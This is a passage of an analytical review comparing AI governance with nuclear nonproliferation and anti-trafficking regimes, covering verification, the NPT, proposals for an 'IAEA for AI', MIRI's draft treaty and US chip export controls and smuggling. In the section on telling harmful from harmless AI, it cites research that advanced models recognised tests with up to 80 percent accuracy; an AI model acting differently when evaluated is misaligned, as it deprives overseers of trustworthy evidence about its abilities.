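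Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could ease the problem by reporting only whether a state is complying. The IAEA comes close to this, though a state may still fear that spies will infiltrate the inspectors, as the CIA did in Iraq. Better satellites also help by reducing the need for inspectors. Coe and Vaynman defend a much-criticised gap in the 2015 Iran deal, which monitored nuclear plants closely but gave inspectors no easy access to military bases. Access to the bases would have helped the United States choose targets, so Iran might have rejected a stricter deal. Imperfect monitoring can also be enough to deter cheating.

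### The NPT as a deal between the superpowers

Detection deters only if someone acts on it. In an earlier paper, *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman argue that the United States and the Soviet Union took on that role together.

Scholars have usually described the NPT either as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on other countries, or as a bargain in which those countries gave up the bomb in exchange for nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. Coe and Vaynman combine the two accounts. In their account, coercing every country would have taken too much effort, so most had to join willingly because they preferred a world with few nuclear states. But these countries also wanted assurance that someone would stop the few that still sought the bomb.

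The superpowers also had to restrain themselves. Each might have liked to arm its own allies with nuclear weapons, but the other would then have done the same. Neither would have gained much, and both would have lost influence over allies that no longer depended on them. In the compliance condition, R is a world in which neither superpower lets its allies have the bomb, and P is one in which both do. Detection is likely because an ally's bomb deters nobody unless others know about it.

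Several kinds of evidence support this account. Until well into the 1960s, both superpowers saw advantages in letting certain allies have nuclear weapons. They changed course because France and China became harder to manage once they were pursuing or had acquired their own. The superpowers agreed on the wording of the NPT's first article, pressed other countries to join and stopped helping states that wanted the bomb. They reached this understanding in private and sometimes disguised it. Coe and Vaynman also compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply with the treaty, and found the pattern they expected.

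In the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues, Coe adds that President Johnson's expert panel on proliferation recognised that the United States could not stop the spread of nuclear weapons without Soviet help.

*Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017) presents four reviews of the 2015 paper and related work. One reviewer, the historian Leopoldo Nuti, accepts that the superpowers colluded but disputes the reason. He argues that Soviet missiles could by then reach the United States and that both sides wanted to stabilise Europe, above all by keeping the bomb from West Germany. He quotes a Soviet diplomat who said that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, whereas a West German one could bring a third world war. The Soviet Union did not criticise India's 1974 nuclear test.

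Nuti's evidence and the American treatment of Israel and Pakistan suggest that the superpowers enforced the rules selectively. Coe and Vaynman argue that their theory implies the treaty regime substantially reduced proliferation, but this prediction of the model does not show how many states would have built the bomb without the NPT.

The theory also requires two superpowers willing to cooperate. Macdonald asks whether the United States could bear the burden of enforcing the rules alone, and whether China would help as the Soviet Union did. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) warns that great-power competition is eroding the system. Russia's and China's votes on Iran in September 2026 also suggest this. A similar deal on AI between the United States and China might keep the most advanced systems from other countries, but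 it would not limit what those two countries build.

### Telling military from civilian use

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why inspections are acceptable for some technologies but not others. Almost every weapon shares some technology with civilian products, so they look at two properties of that overlap.

The first property, distinguishability, is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how countries develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they could convert civilian versions to military use. The second, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. A widely used technology is riskier to inspect because inspectors can learn about many other weapons and products by inspecting it.

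Vaynman and Volpe applied this to 24 technologies. Some changed over time, which gave them 29 cases.

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites | Agreements with few or restricted inspections: warships, aircraft, tanks |
| Hard to tell apart | Agreements possible with close inspection or a narrow scope: nuclear and chemical technology | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, space technology since 1970 |

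Civilian and military nuclear plants are hard to tell apart, but nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses, so an inspector in an enrichment plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal the secrets of their nuclear industry, but did not mention risks to other military secrets. They also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

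By contrast, the superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit weapons that attack satellites, and failed each time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle banned as a weapon, and the United States could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about other American uses of space.

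Long-range missiles became easier to limit during the same period. A proposed freeze failed in 1964, but the SALT talks succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that American satellites could already see the main Soviet launch sites in 1962, but the Soviet Union used the same rockets and pads for missiles and spaceflight. By the early 1970s, its missiles were in silos and its space rockets had become larger and visibly different. Better satellites probably helped as well as this separation, since the satellites still had to find and count the silos.

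The theory fits most of the cases, but the test is weaker than a sample of 29 suggests, because Vaynman and Volpe rated the technologies themselves, knowing how the negotiations had turned out. They also count the Biological Weapons Convention, the one agreement in the dead zone, as support for the theory because nobody could verify it. Overlap with civilian technology can also have advantages. Pauly (2021), in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argues that a government caught seeking the bomb can back down more easily if it can claim its work was always peaceful.

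Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. A military AI system may look the same as a civilian one unless inspectors can examine its inner workings, and AI is likely to spread through so many weapons and products that governments will refuse such access. They expect these problems to be insurmountable and suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess. But other states could then respond only after the harm was done.

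This conclusion goes beyond their evidence. They left out technologies that only form part of weapons or improve them, such as microprocessors, and they describe AI as an "enabling technology" for many other capabilities. Governments could also avoid the need to tell military from civilian AI by limiting both. Coe and Vaynman note that the powers of the 1930s could similarly have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, to make limits on armies easier to check. The economic cost would have been enormous, and a broad limit on AI could have the same drawback.

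### Whether good compliance means a treaty is working

Compliance with treaties is generally thought to be high, even though governments rarely punish violations. Scholars disagree about what this implies. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On compliance*, argue that nobody can verify general claims about how often states keep their agreements. They assume that governments usually intend to comply, and trace many violations to unclear rules or a lack of money, staff and expertise. If they are right, clearer rules and practical help should work better than punishment.

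Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but think we can learn little from this about enforcement. Governments write the treaties they join, and often promise little more than they would have done anyway. In such a shallow treaty, T is close to R, so governments comply even without monitoring. A deeper treaty requires them to give up something they want, which raises T, so it needs better detection or harsher penalties. High compliance with shallow treaties is therefore weak evidence that a deep one would hold without enforcement.

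The NPT is shallow for countries with no interest in the bomb, because it requires little change in their behaviour, and deep for a country like Iraq, which wanted one. Chayes and Chayes argue that states usually break treaties because the rules are unclear or because they lack the capacity to comply. This explanation fits some of the smaller problems under the NPT, such as Japan's trouble measuring its plutonium, but not the secret programmes in Iraq and Libya, whose leaders understood the rules and spent heavily to evade them.

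The trafficking record supports both explanations. Some of the Protocol's terms, such as "abuse of a position of vulnerability", are vague enough for courts to interpret them differently, and poor countries may struggle to pay for shelters and trained investigators. But a lack of capacity cannot explain why rich countries also avoided firm duties to protect victims. It also does not easily explain why so many African governments outlawed trafficking but not membership of an organised criminal group, since each required only a new law.

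Scam compounds in Southeast Asia need different remedies in different places. Punishing Myanmar's government would not close the compounds on militia land. Cambodia's government has much more control over its territory, and it arrested Prince Group's chairman within months of the American and British sanctions.

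## Comparative studies of nuclear technology, trafficking and AI

Vaynman and Volpe compared AI with two dozen other technologies, but on only two properties. Other researchers have compared AI with nuclear technology in more detail, to draw lessons for how governments might control AI. Hatz reviewed 43 of these works in 2025.

Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that mentioned AI alongside terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", then went through the reference lists of the works selected. Hatz included works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or institutions. Hatz left out works that did not engage closely enough with a nuclear case or theory, or that made no recommendations.

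These rules make sense for collecting lessons, but the 43 works are therefore a poor guide to how many experts find the comparison useful. Someone who thinks nuclear history has nothing to teach about AI is unlikely to write a detailed study comparing the two. The works also share much of their evidence, because many return to the same few cases, such as the wartime bomb project, the Baruch Plan and the work of the IAEA.

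Hatz sorts them into four problem areas:

- The early years of a technology. Grace studied the physicist Leo Szilard, who tried to keep research on nuclear fission secret before the bomb existed, and found that he had limited success at best. Ord found that Soviet spies got past the security of the American bomb project, and concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope of keeping a lead over their rivals.
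- International security. Stafford and colleagues modelled a technology race and found that spending on safety can increase the danger, because it can encourage developers to release less mature systems sooner. Ding studied American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. The more complex the technology, the more trust the two sides needed, since each risked exposing sensitive information.
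- International institutions and agreements. Many writers propose an agency like the IAEA, though most analyses stress how poorly it would fit AI. Baker is more hopeful, arguing that checking compliance could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods in advance.
- Domestic safety rules. These works look at how governments regulate nuclear power stations, assign liability for accidents and learn from near misses. Hatz describes them as quite optimistic, perhaps because a government can adopt such rules without a rival's consent.

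Hatz argues that the differences between nuclear technology and AI can be instructive. If safeguards work because inspectors can weigh plutonium, for example, an AI agreement will need something else to measure. Hatz is replying to critics, who often dismiss the comparison because AI is software, private companies lead its development, and it has uses throughout the economy. Henry A. Kissinger's *The Path to AI Arms Control* calls the differences "at least as significant as the similarities" but still presents nuclear lessons as the best guidance available. Researchers also use concepts such as deterrence to describe how AI rivalry differs from the Cold War, and cite the bold plans of the 1940s to show that governments have taken such ideas seriously.

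This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it counts a comparison as useful whether or not the policy would carry over. A government therefore cannot choose a policy just because the comparison is useful in this sense. Statesmen once discussed international ownership of uranium mines, but this shows only that such a plan can be considered.

### Nuclear weapons, trafficking and AI compared

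Comparing AI with human trafficking as well as nuclear technology helps to separate the features AI shares with a weapon that states build from those it shares with a crime that private individuals commit.

| Property | Nuclear weapons | Human trafficking | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who carries it out | Governments | Private criminals, some with officials' protection | A few large companies at the frontier, and many users of released models |
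| Inputs | Scarce radioactive material, made in large plants | Nothing scarce | Scarce chips and large data centres, but also algorithms that anyone can copy |
| Telling harmful from useful forms | Hard, but inspectors can measure enrichment | Hard from outside, because forced work can look ordinary | Hard, because one model can do both |
| Commercial value forgone | Little, because nuclear power stays legal | None that is lawful | Potentially enormous under a halt, much less under safety rules |
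| Violations the world can survive | A few, judging by the record so far | Many, though each does grave harm | Disputed, and possibly none for superintelligence |
| Speed of change | Slow | Moderate, as recruiters move online | Very fast |
| Agreement on the danger | Broad | Nearly universal in words | Weak |

Training the most advanced AI models is a huge industrial project, like a nuclear programme. Belfield (2024) estimates in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that regulators could concentrate on 5 to 10 companies. But once a company releases a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can copy and modify them. Controlling what people then do with the model is much more like policing traffickers than inspecting reactors.

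Vermeer (2024) makes a similar distinction in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*. He thinks nuclear-style governance may suit AI that is dangerous, expensive and dependent on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. The rules for genetic engineering may be a better model for AI that is dangerous but widely accessible.

Dangerous AI is harder to tell from harmless AI than dangerous nuclear technology is from harmless nuclear technology. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that inspectors can count centrifuges, but a test of an AI system can only prove that it has a dangerous ability, not that it lacks one. Inspectors can also measure uranium without knowing how to build a bomb, but they may need abilities equal to an AI system's to judge what it can do. Rost cites research in which advanced models recognised tests with up to 80 percent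 accuracy.

The commercial stakes also differ greatly. The NPT let its members keep nuclear power, which supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, puts investment in AI at up to $9 trillion over the next five years. The nearest precedent for giving up a large, once-lawful business is the Atlantic slave trade, which Britain suppressed at great cost to itself.

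Agreement on the danger may matter less than many critics suppose. Several writers in Hatz's review contrast today's disputes about AI with the shared alarm after Hiroshima, but the Baruch Plan failed despite that alarm. Governments also avoided firm duties to protect trafficking victims, though nearly all of them condemn trafficking.

### Compute and fissile material

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that companies use to train and run AI. Many proposals treat it like fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium in a bomb. Governments cannot easily control what physicists or programmers know, but they can control expensive physical goods made in a few factories.

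Belfield likens training an AI model to enriching uranium and argues that chips may be even easier to control. Each item of nuclear equipment that suppliers restrict has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. The most advanced AI chips also make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips, so controls could leave most of the electronics industry unaffected. By 2030 the largest training run might need 5 gigawatts of power, about the output of the biggest nuclear power stations, and a data centre of that size would be very hard to hide.

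In some ways a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium. The same chip or centrifuge can make a harmless product or a dangerous one, and it is not used up in the process. An inspector therefore has to know where the chips are and what they are used for.

Chips are also harder to track than nuclear material. They are not radioactive, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes, so radiation detectors at borders cannot pick them up. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) support a worldwide system of chip controls but acknowledge that factories make millions of chips a year and that chips are easy to carry. The difficulty of tracking chips matters less while the most advanced training needs many thousands of them in one place, since a smuggler would have to move a great many.

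Better algorithms could remove that protection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) relies on an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. Suppose inspectors monitor every group of 16 or more H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. To keep the same control over what people could build, they would have to monitor groups of about 5 chips after one year, 2 after two years and less than a single chip after three. Within about five years, the rule would cover many home computers. Nuclear inspectors do not face this problem, because nobody has found a way to make a bomb from a few grams of uranium.

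The comparison with nuclear material fails most clearly for trained models. Copying a model leaves the original intact, so it creates no shortfall of the kind that accountants may notice when someone steals plutonium. Whoever copies the model can then supply it to any number of others. Controls on chips may therefore delay the first dangerous model but do much less to contain it afterwards, although running it for many users would still take a lot of compute.

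Belfield sees chips as easier to control than uranium in one respect, because they go out of date so quickly that a country cannot stockpile them and has to keep buying new ones to stay competitive. But this gives suppliers leverage only while the technology keeps advancing. If governments halted progress, old chips would no longer fall behind, and a hidden stock of them would remain dangerous. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want governments to track down the chips that already exist.

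### The case for building on the nuclear model

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, check compliance and share the benefits of AI, much as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. Under a supporting "Secure Chips Agreement", members would refuse to export large quantities of advanced chips to any country the agency had not found compliant, just as the NPT places restrictions on nuclear exports to countries without safeguards.

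One of the three main objections critics have raised to an "IAEA for AI" is that governments agree far less about the dangers of AI than they did about nuclear weapons when they founded the IAEA in 1957. Belfield answers that the leading governments already see advanced AI as a possible threat to national security, and that testing each new model will provide evidence about how serious the threat is. This answer was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. Ferguson reports that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress not to create any new federal body to regulate AI, and Rost notes that the United States has withdrawn from commitments to test models jointly with other countries. Tests will also provide weaker evidence than Belfield hoped if models can recognise when they are being tested.

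Belfield answers the objection that AI is intangible software by arguing that this is true of the finished model but not of the equipment and energy needed to train it. This is a good answer as long as dangerous models need enormous data centres. Belfield says the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly, companies could spread training across many sites, or more compute stopped producing better models.

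Belfield rejects the remaining objection, that the IAEA has failed, saying that most assessments consider it remarkably successful at agreeing standards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring compliance. The inspection record supports the claim about monitoring at declared sites but not at secret ones, and an AI agency could likewise miss unregistered data centres.

China's likely absence is a larger gap in the plan. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, because of general hostility, China's objections to export controls and Western fears of spying. Such a group could set common standards, but it would leave out the country most able to compete with its members. The NPT, by contrast, depended on cooperation between the two main rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union.

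The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American organisation that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Scher and colleagues wrote MIRI's draft agreement, which would put two rivals, the United States and China, in joint charge and invite other countries to join. MIRI's *Summary* names the NPT as the model for the opening article, but the draft is much stricter.

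| | NPT | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may have the technology | Five recognised nuclear powers | Nobody |
| What inspectors check | Nuclear material in peaceful use | Chips, training runs and research |
| Leaving | Three months' notice | Twelve months' notice, during which the others may remove the means to build superintelligence |
| Penalties in the text | None | Sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attack |
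| Review | Every five years | Every three years |

The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 20 times that amount. People could keep using existing models. Groups of more than 16 H100 chips would have to move into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rules would apply to some university laboratories as well as the largest companies.

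The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise undermine the limits on training. One precedent MIRI cites is the American law of 1946 that made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. The precedent is discouraging, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb three years later. Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors could interview the relevant researchers because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That so few people have them is less reassuring now that AI systems write much of the code at leading companies.

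MIRI's draft is so strict because MIRI thinks the world could not survive a single violation. A note to the version on the website If Anyone Builds It acknowledges that four countries got the bomb despite the NPT, but compares the creation of even one superintelligence by an outsider to an all-out nuclear war. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which also borrows from the IAEA, would instead give violators a chance to fix the problem under closer monitoring, and suspend their certification only if they persisted. This gradual response is sensible if early violations do limited harm, but dangerous if MIRI is right.

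Elsewhere on the If Anyone Builds It website, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* is more positive about nuclear history. It says humanity has done "a pretty good job" of managing proliferation and points out that even North Korea has not used its weapons. But restraint in using a technology doesn't help if building it is enough to cause a catastrophe.

The website argues more convincingly that the incentives would differ. A bomb can make the country that builds it safer, but an uncontrollable superintelligence would kill its makers too. A country would therefore be worse off cheating than complying, which would satisfy the compliance condition even without inspections and penalties. This works only if leaders believe the danger is real. The website concedes that a government might take the gamble if it saw a 95 percent chance of great power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Scher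 and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt.

### The case that no major power will bind itself

*Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, published by R Street, an American think tank that favours limited regulation, calls bans and pauses on AI development largely futile. It argues that no major power will promise not to develop AI while its adversaries are openly or secretly developing theirs. It accepts that treaties can help against some malicious uses of AI, as they did with nuclear and chemical weapons, but recommends that the United States keep up with its rivals while working with other governments.

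The best historical support for this view is Emery-Xu and colleagues' claim that major powers have given up important weapons only when they had substitutes. AI would be especially hard to give up because it promises wealth as well as military strength. NIPP (2026), an American defence policy institute, adds that the United States and China have fundamentally opposed aims for the world order. That makes trust harder, but Washington and Moscow also had opposed aims when they signed their arms treaties.

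Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reach a similar conclusion based on the nature of the technology. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), they describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something others cannot get elsewhere. They think a few firms' control of advanced chips is temporary because China has strong reasons to catch up, and they cite reports of large-scale smuggling. Belfield expects that control to last because it took decades and trillions of dollars to build.

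Horowitz and Kahn also argue that a country either has the bomb or does not, whereas AI becomes more valuable by degrees. Even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, so a treaty has an obvious threshold to enforce. With AI, a slightly weaker model may be good enough for most business and military purposes, so denying a country the best one achieves less. They prefer strengthening existing rules for each industry and setting international standards, as governments have done for aviation.

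R Street's argument is stronger against a country pausing alone than against a mutual agreement. Under the INF Treaty, neither side had to restrict itself first, because both destroyed their missiles at the same time, under inspection. The claim about substitutes can also support a different conclusion from R Street's. Hatz writes that Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves propose an "NPT+", under which a limited number of states would have advanced AI, follow shared rules on its use and pass on some of the benefits.

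### The case that it depends on shared vulnerability

Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, take a middle position, which Hatz summarises. They contrast the failed Baruch Plan with the NPT, which they think became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further. They consider a similar agreement on AI unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like and see how they would all gain from restraint.

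The timing fits this account, since Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* dates the start of serious negotiations to 1965, when Soviet missiles could already reach the United States. But mutual vulnerability may have mattered less than the fear of a West German bomb, and one treaty is not enough evidence to tell which was essential. The treaty was also weak at first, and Bunk, which carries an extract from the same essay, compares it in those years to a white picket fence. Governments had decades to strengthen it, but they may have less time to act on AI.

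It is unclear what would make the major powers feel equally vulnerable to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues, whom Hatz also reviews, suggest that each could threaten to sabotage the other's most dangerous projects, for example by attacking data centres. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that this threat is not credible. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), James Fearon argues that AI with human-level abilities will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. If so, the country that lost an AI race could still deter an attack, which might make both sides less desperate to win but also make an agreement seem less urgent.

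Losing control of AI would threaten every country, including the one in the lead, so fear of it could provide the shared vulnerability instead. Boudreaux and colleagues are closer to MIRI than they first appear, because both think an agreement depends on what leaders come to believe. MIRI is preparing the text of an agreement in case a crisis or public pressure changes leaders' minds.

### Disagreements about history and about AI

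These writers mostly agree on who built the bomb and who signed which treaties. Their historical disputes are about how well the IAEA has performed, whether major powers have ever given up something they badly wanted, and why the superpowers agreed on the NPT. More archival work could help with all three.

Their conclusions depend more on their disagreements about AI, which nuclear history cannot settle. Belfield's argument only holds if dangerous AI continues to require enormous amounts of compute, and Horowitz and Kahn doubt that it will. MIRI expects that AI developed beyond some point would destroy everyone. Horowitz and Kahn call superintelligence an "ambiguous and unproven concept", though they accept that it could give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make AI more like nuclear weapons.

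### What trafficking adds

Comparisons between AI and human trafficking are hard to find in this debate, though Hatz's review covers only nuclear comparisons and so cannot show how rare trafficking ones are. The closest is Ferguson's comparison with illegal drugs, which likens the leading AI companies to the American Mafia families of the 1950s and 1960s. Those families competed for a fast-growing narcotics market, and the FBI could not restrain them. The comparison is mainly about ruthless competition. Ferguson's remedy is arms control between the United States and China, which would also take some pressure off the companies.

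Several AI proposals borrow tools for policing private business. Al Ramiah and colleagues would make cloud companies check who their largest customers are and what those customers are doing, as banks must to prevent money laundering. They would also limit chip production with quotas like those the United States sets for controlled drugs. Belfield describes a proposal by Trager and colleagues for an organisation, modelled partly on the Financial Action Task Force, that would certify countries instead of inspecting companies.

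The American grades for anti-trafficking efforts suggest that certification could change countries' laws more easily than their actual practice. Losing access to advanced chips would be a much heavier penalty than a bad grade, but it would lose its force if people could build dangerous AI with a few ordinary chips.

The trafficking record is most relevant in that situation, because a ban would have to stop far more people. Suppose that each group able to build a dangerous system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so secretly in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is about 1 percent with ten such groups and 63 percent with a thousand. Stopping 999 out of every 1,000 would-be traffickers would come close to solving the trafficking problem, but the same success rate could be disastrous for AI if one violation were enough to cause a catastrophe.

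Some governments might also shelter the violators. Belfield expects countries with strict rules to cut off chips to any "compute haven" that undercuts them. The scam compounds in Southeast Asia suggest that cutting off supplies may not be enough when local officials or militias share the profits.

Secret AI projects could be even harder to discover than trafficking. Trafficking victims sometimes escape, and charities and relatives look for them. An AI project may have no victims until it does harm, so the authorities would depend on suppliers, electricity records and employees willing to talk. MIRI's draft protects whistleblowers for this reason, but a small group of committed people might not include one. Police can also learn from each trafficking case they miss, but that would be little help with AI if the first project they missed caused a catastrophe.

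## Early evidence from AI chip controls and government talks

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the two governments first held official talks on the dangers of AI in May 2024. So far, the chip controls look more like an embargo that smugglers evade than a treaty like the NPT, and the talks have produced no limits on AI development.

### What the United States restricts

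Chips are easier to control than knowledge, which is why many proposals treat compute like fissile material. The United States requires exporters to get a licence before sending the most advanced chips to China. Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, restrict exports of some of it.

The US government has repeatedly changed its export rules for AI chips. It tightened them in October 2023, and in April 2025 it extended them to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had developed to comply with the earlier limits. It lifted that restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the H20. In December 2025 the US government allowed sales of the more powerful H200. A month later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended a presumption that officials would refuse certain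 licences and introduced case-by-case review. One condition is that shipments of a product to China and Macau must not exceed half of its shipments to American users. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November.

The latest rule tightens the controls again. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November, the day the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen. Its main changes are:

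- Exporters need a licence to supply data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Such rentals had generally been legal.
- They also need one to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the buyer belongs to an American company and the exporter meets reporting requirements.
- Chip factories abroad have fewer ways to show that a customer's design falls outside the controls.

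The rule also warns that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or harsher export rules. It formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration plan for controlling chip exports worldwide, which the government never enforced. In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) expects Congress to pass three more measures by the end of the year. One would restrict sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

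The nearest nuclear parallel is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but its members offered trade to buyers that accepted safeguards. China has made no commitments under the chip controls, and no international inspectors check where the chips go. The controls are not tied to how safely China develops AI, so Chinese developers could not get them lifted by being more careful. Coe argued that nuclear threats and rewards change behaviour only when they are conditional. By that standard, the chip controls may reduce what China can build but give it no reason to hold back. This makes them similar to CoCom, the arrangement through which the United States and its allies kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc until 1994.

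### How many chips get through

Researchers usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's compute and 3 percent of the world's.

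Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these. The rest of the estimate depends largely on how much smuggling goes undetected, which nobody knows. Epoch AI assumed that the known cases make up between 10 and 80 percent of the total, and based its central figure of about 25 percent partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Trafficking statistics have the same weakness, since they also miss an unknown number of cases.

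As a check, the researchers made a second estimate from the number of sellers in China and how much each sold. It came to about 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the cases of diverted chips. The figures are reasonably close, but their ranges are so wide that they could easily have agreed by chance.

Earlier estimates were lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS 2025). An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk's started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method.

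Customs records provide separate evidence of smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap does not prove smuggling, just as a gap in plutonium accounts does not prove theft, because customs officers also misclassify goods and disagree about where they came from.

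Epoch AI's figures suggest that smuggled computing power tripled between 2024 and 2025. The number of smuggled chips rose by only about two-thirds, and the rest of the increase came from more powerful chips. A control based on the number of chips would therefore miss much of the growth.

Estimates of China's share of world AI compute differ mainly in what they include. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Adding 3 percentage points for smuggled chips brings the share to about 8 percent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72 percent in the United States. None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented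 chips together probably make up almost half of the compute China uses.

### Prosecutions

American prosecutors brought the largest case in March 2026, when they charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling. They allege that $2.5 billion of servers went to a front company and that most were diverted to China. They specifically allege that $510 million worth arrived there. In Singapore, the chief executive of Aperia, a cloud company that was an official Nvidia partner, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation. Most of the large allegations remain unproven.

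American officials also suspect that Megaspeed, another Singaporean company, sent some of its chips to China. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 chips, and in late 2025 Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 but, according to McGuire, did not say how many chips Megaspeed had received. McGuire concludes that leaving enforcement to private companies is risky.

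The chip controls resemble the campaigns against trafficking in that private dealers break the rules for profit and the authorities do not know how much smuggling they miss. Dealers can resell chips for up to about twice the manufacturer's price. Selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, so its police have no reason to help. Britain had a similar problem with the slave trade to Brazil, which fell sharply only once Brazil enforced its own ban. China has no comparable reason to act, because the American controls are aimed at it.

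### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

Export controls have probably slowed China's chip industry. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. They argue that the controls block the main ways Huawei could expand. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall to about 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028 if the company cannot get foreign memory chips.

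*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents. That makes it one of the largest in China, but it has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is about eight times Horinger's capacity, so smuggling may have given China more computing power than several sites of this size. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

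Cottier and Bye made their estimate by counting the cooling units on the buildings in satellite photographs, working out how much power the computers inside could use, and combining this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. Their method matters for any future agreement because it shows that outsiders can find a large data centre and roughly judge its size without the owner's consent. The United States and the Soviet Union used satellites in a similar way to count missile silos for the SALT agreements. But the 90 percent range, 36,000 to 141,000, is too wide to enforce a precise limit, and the photographs cannot show what the chips are computing.

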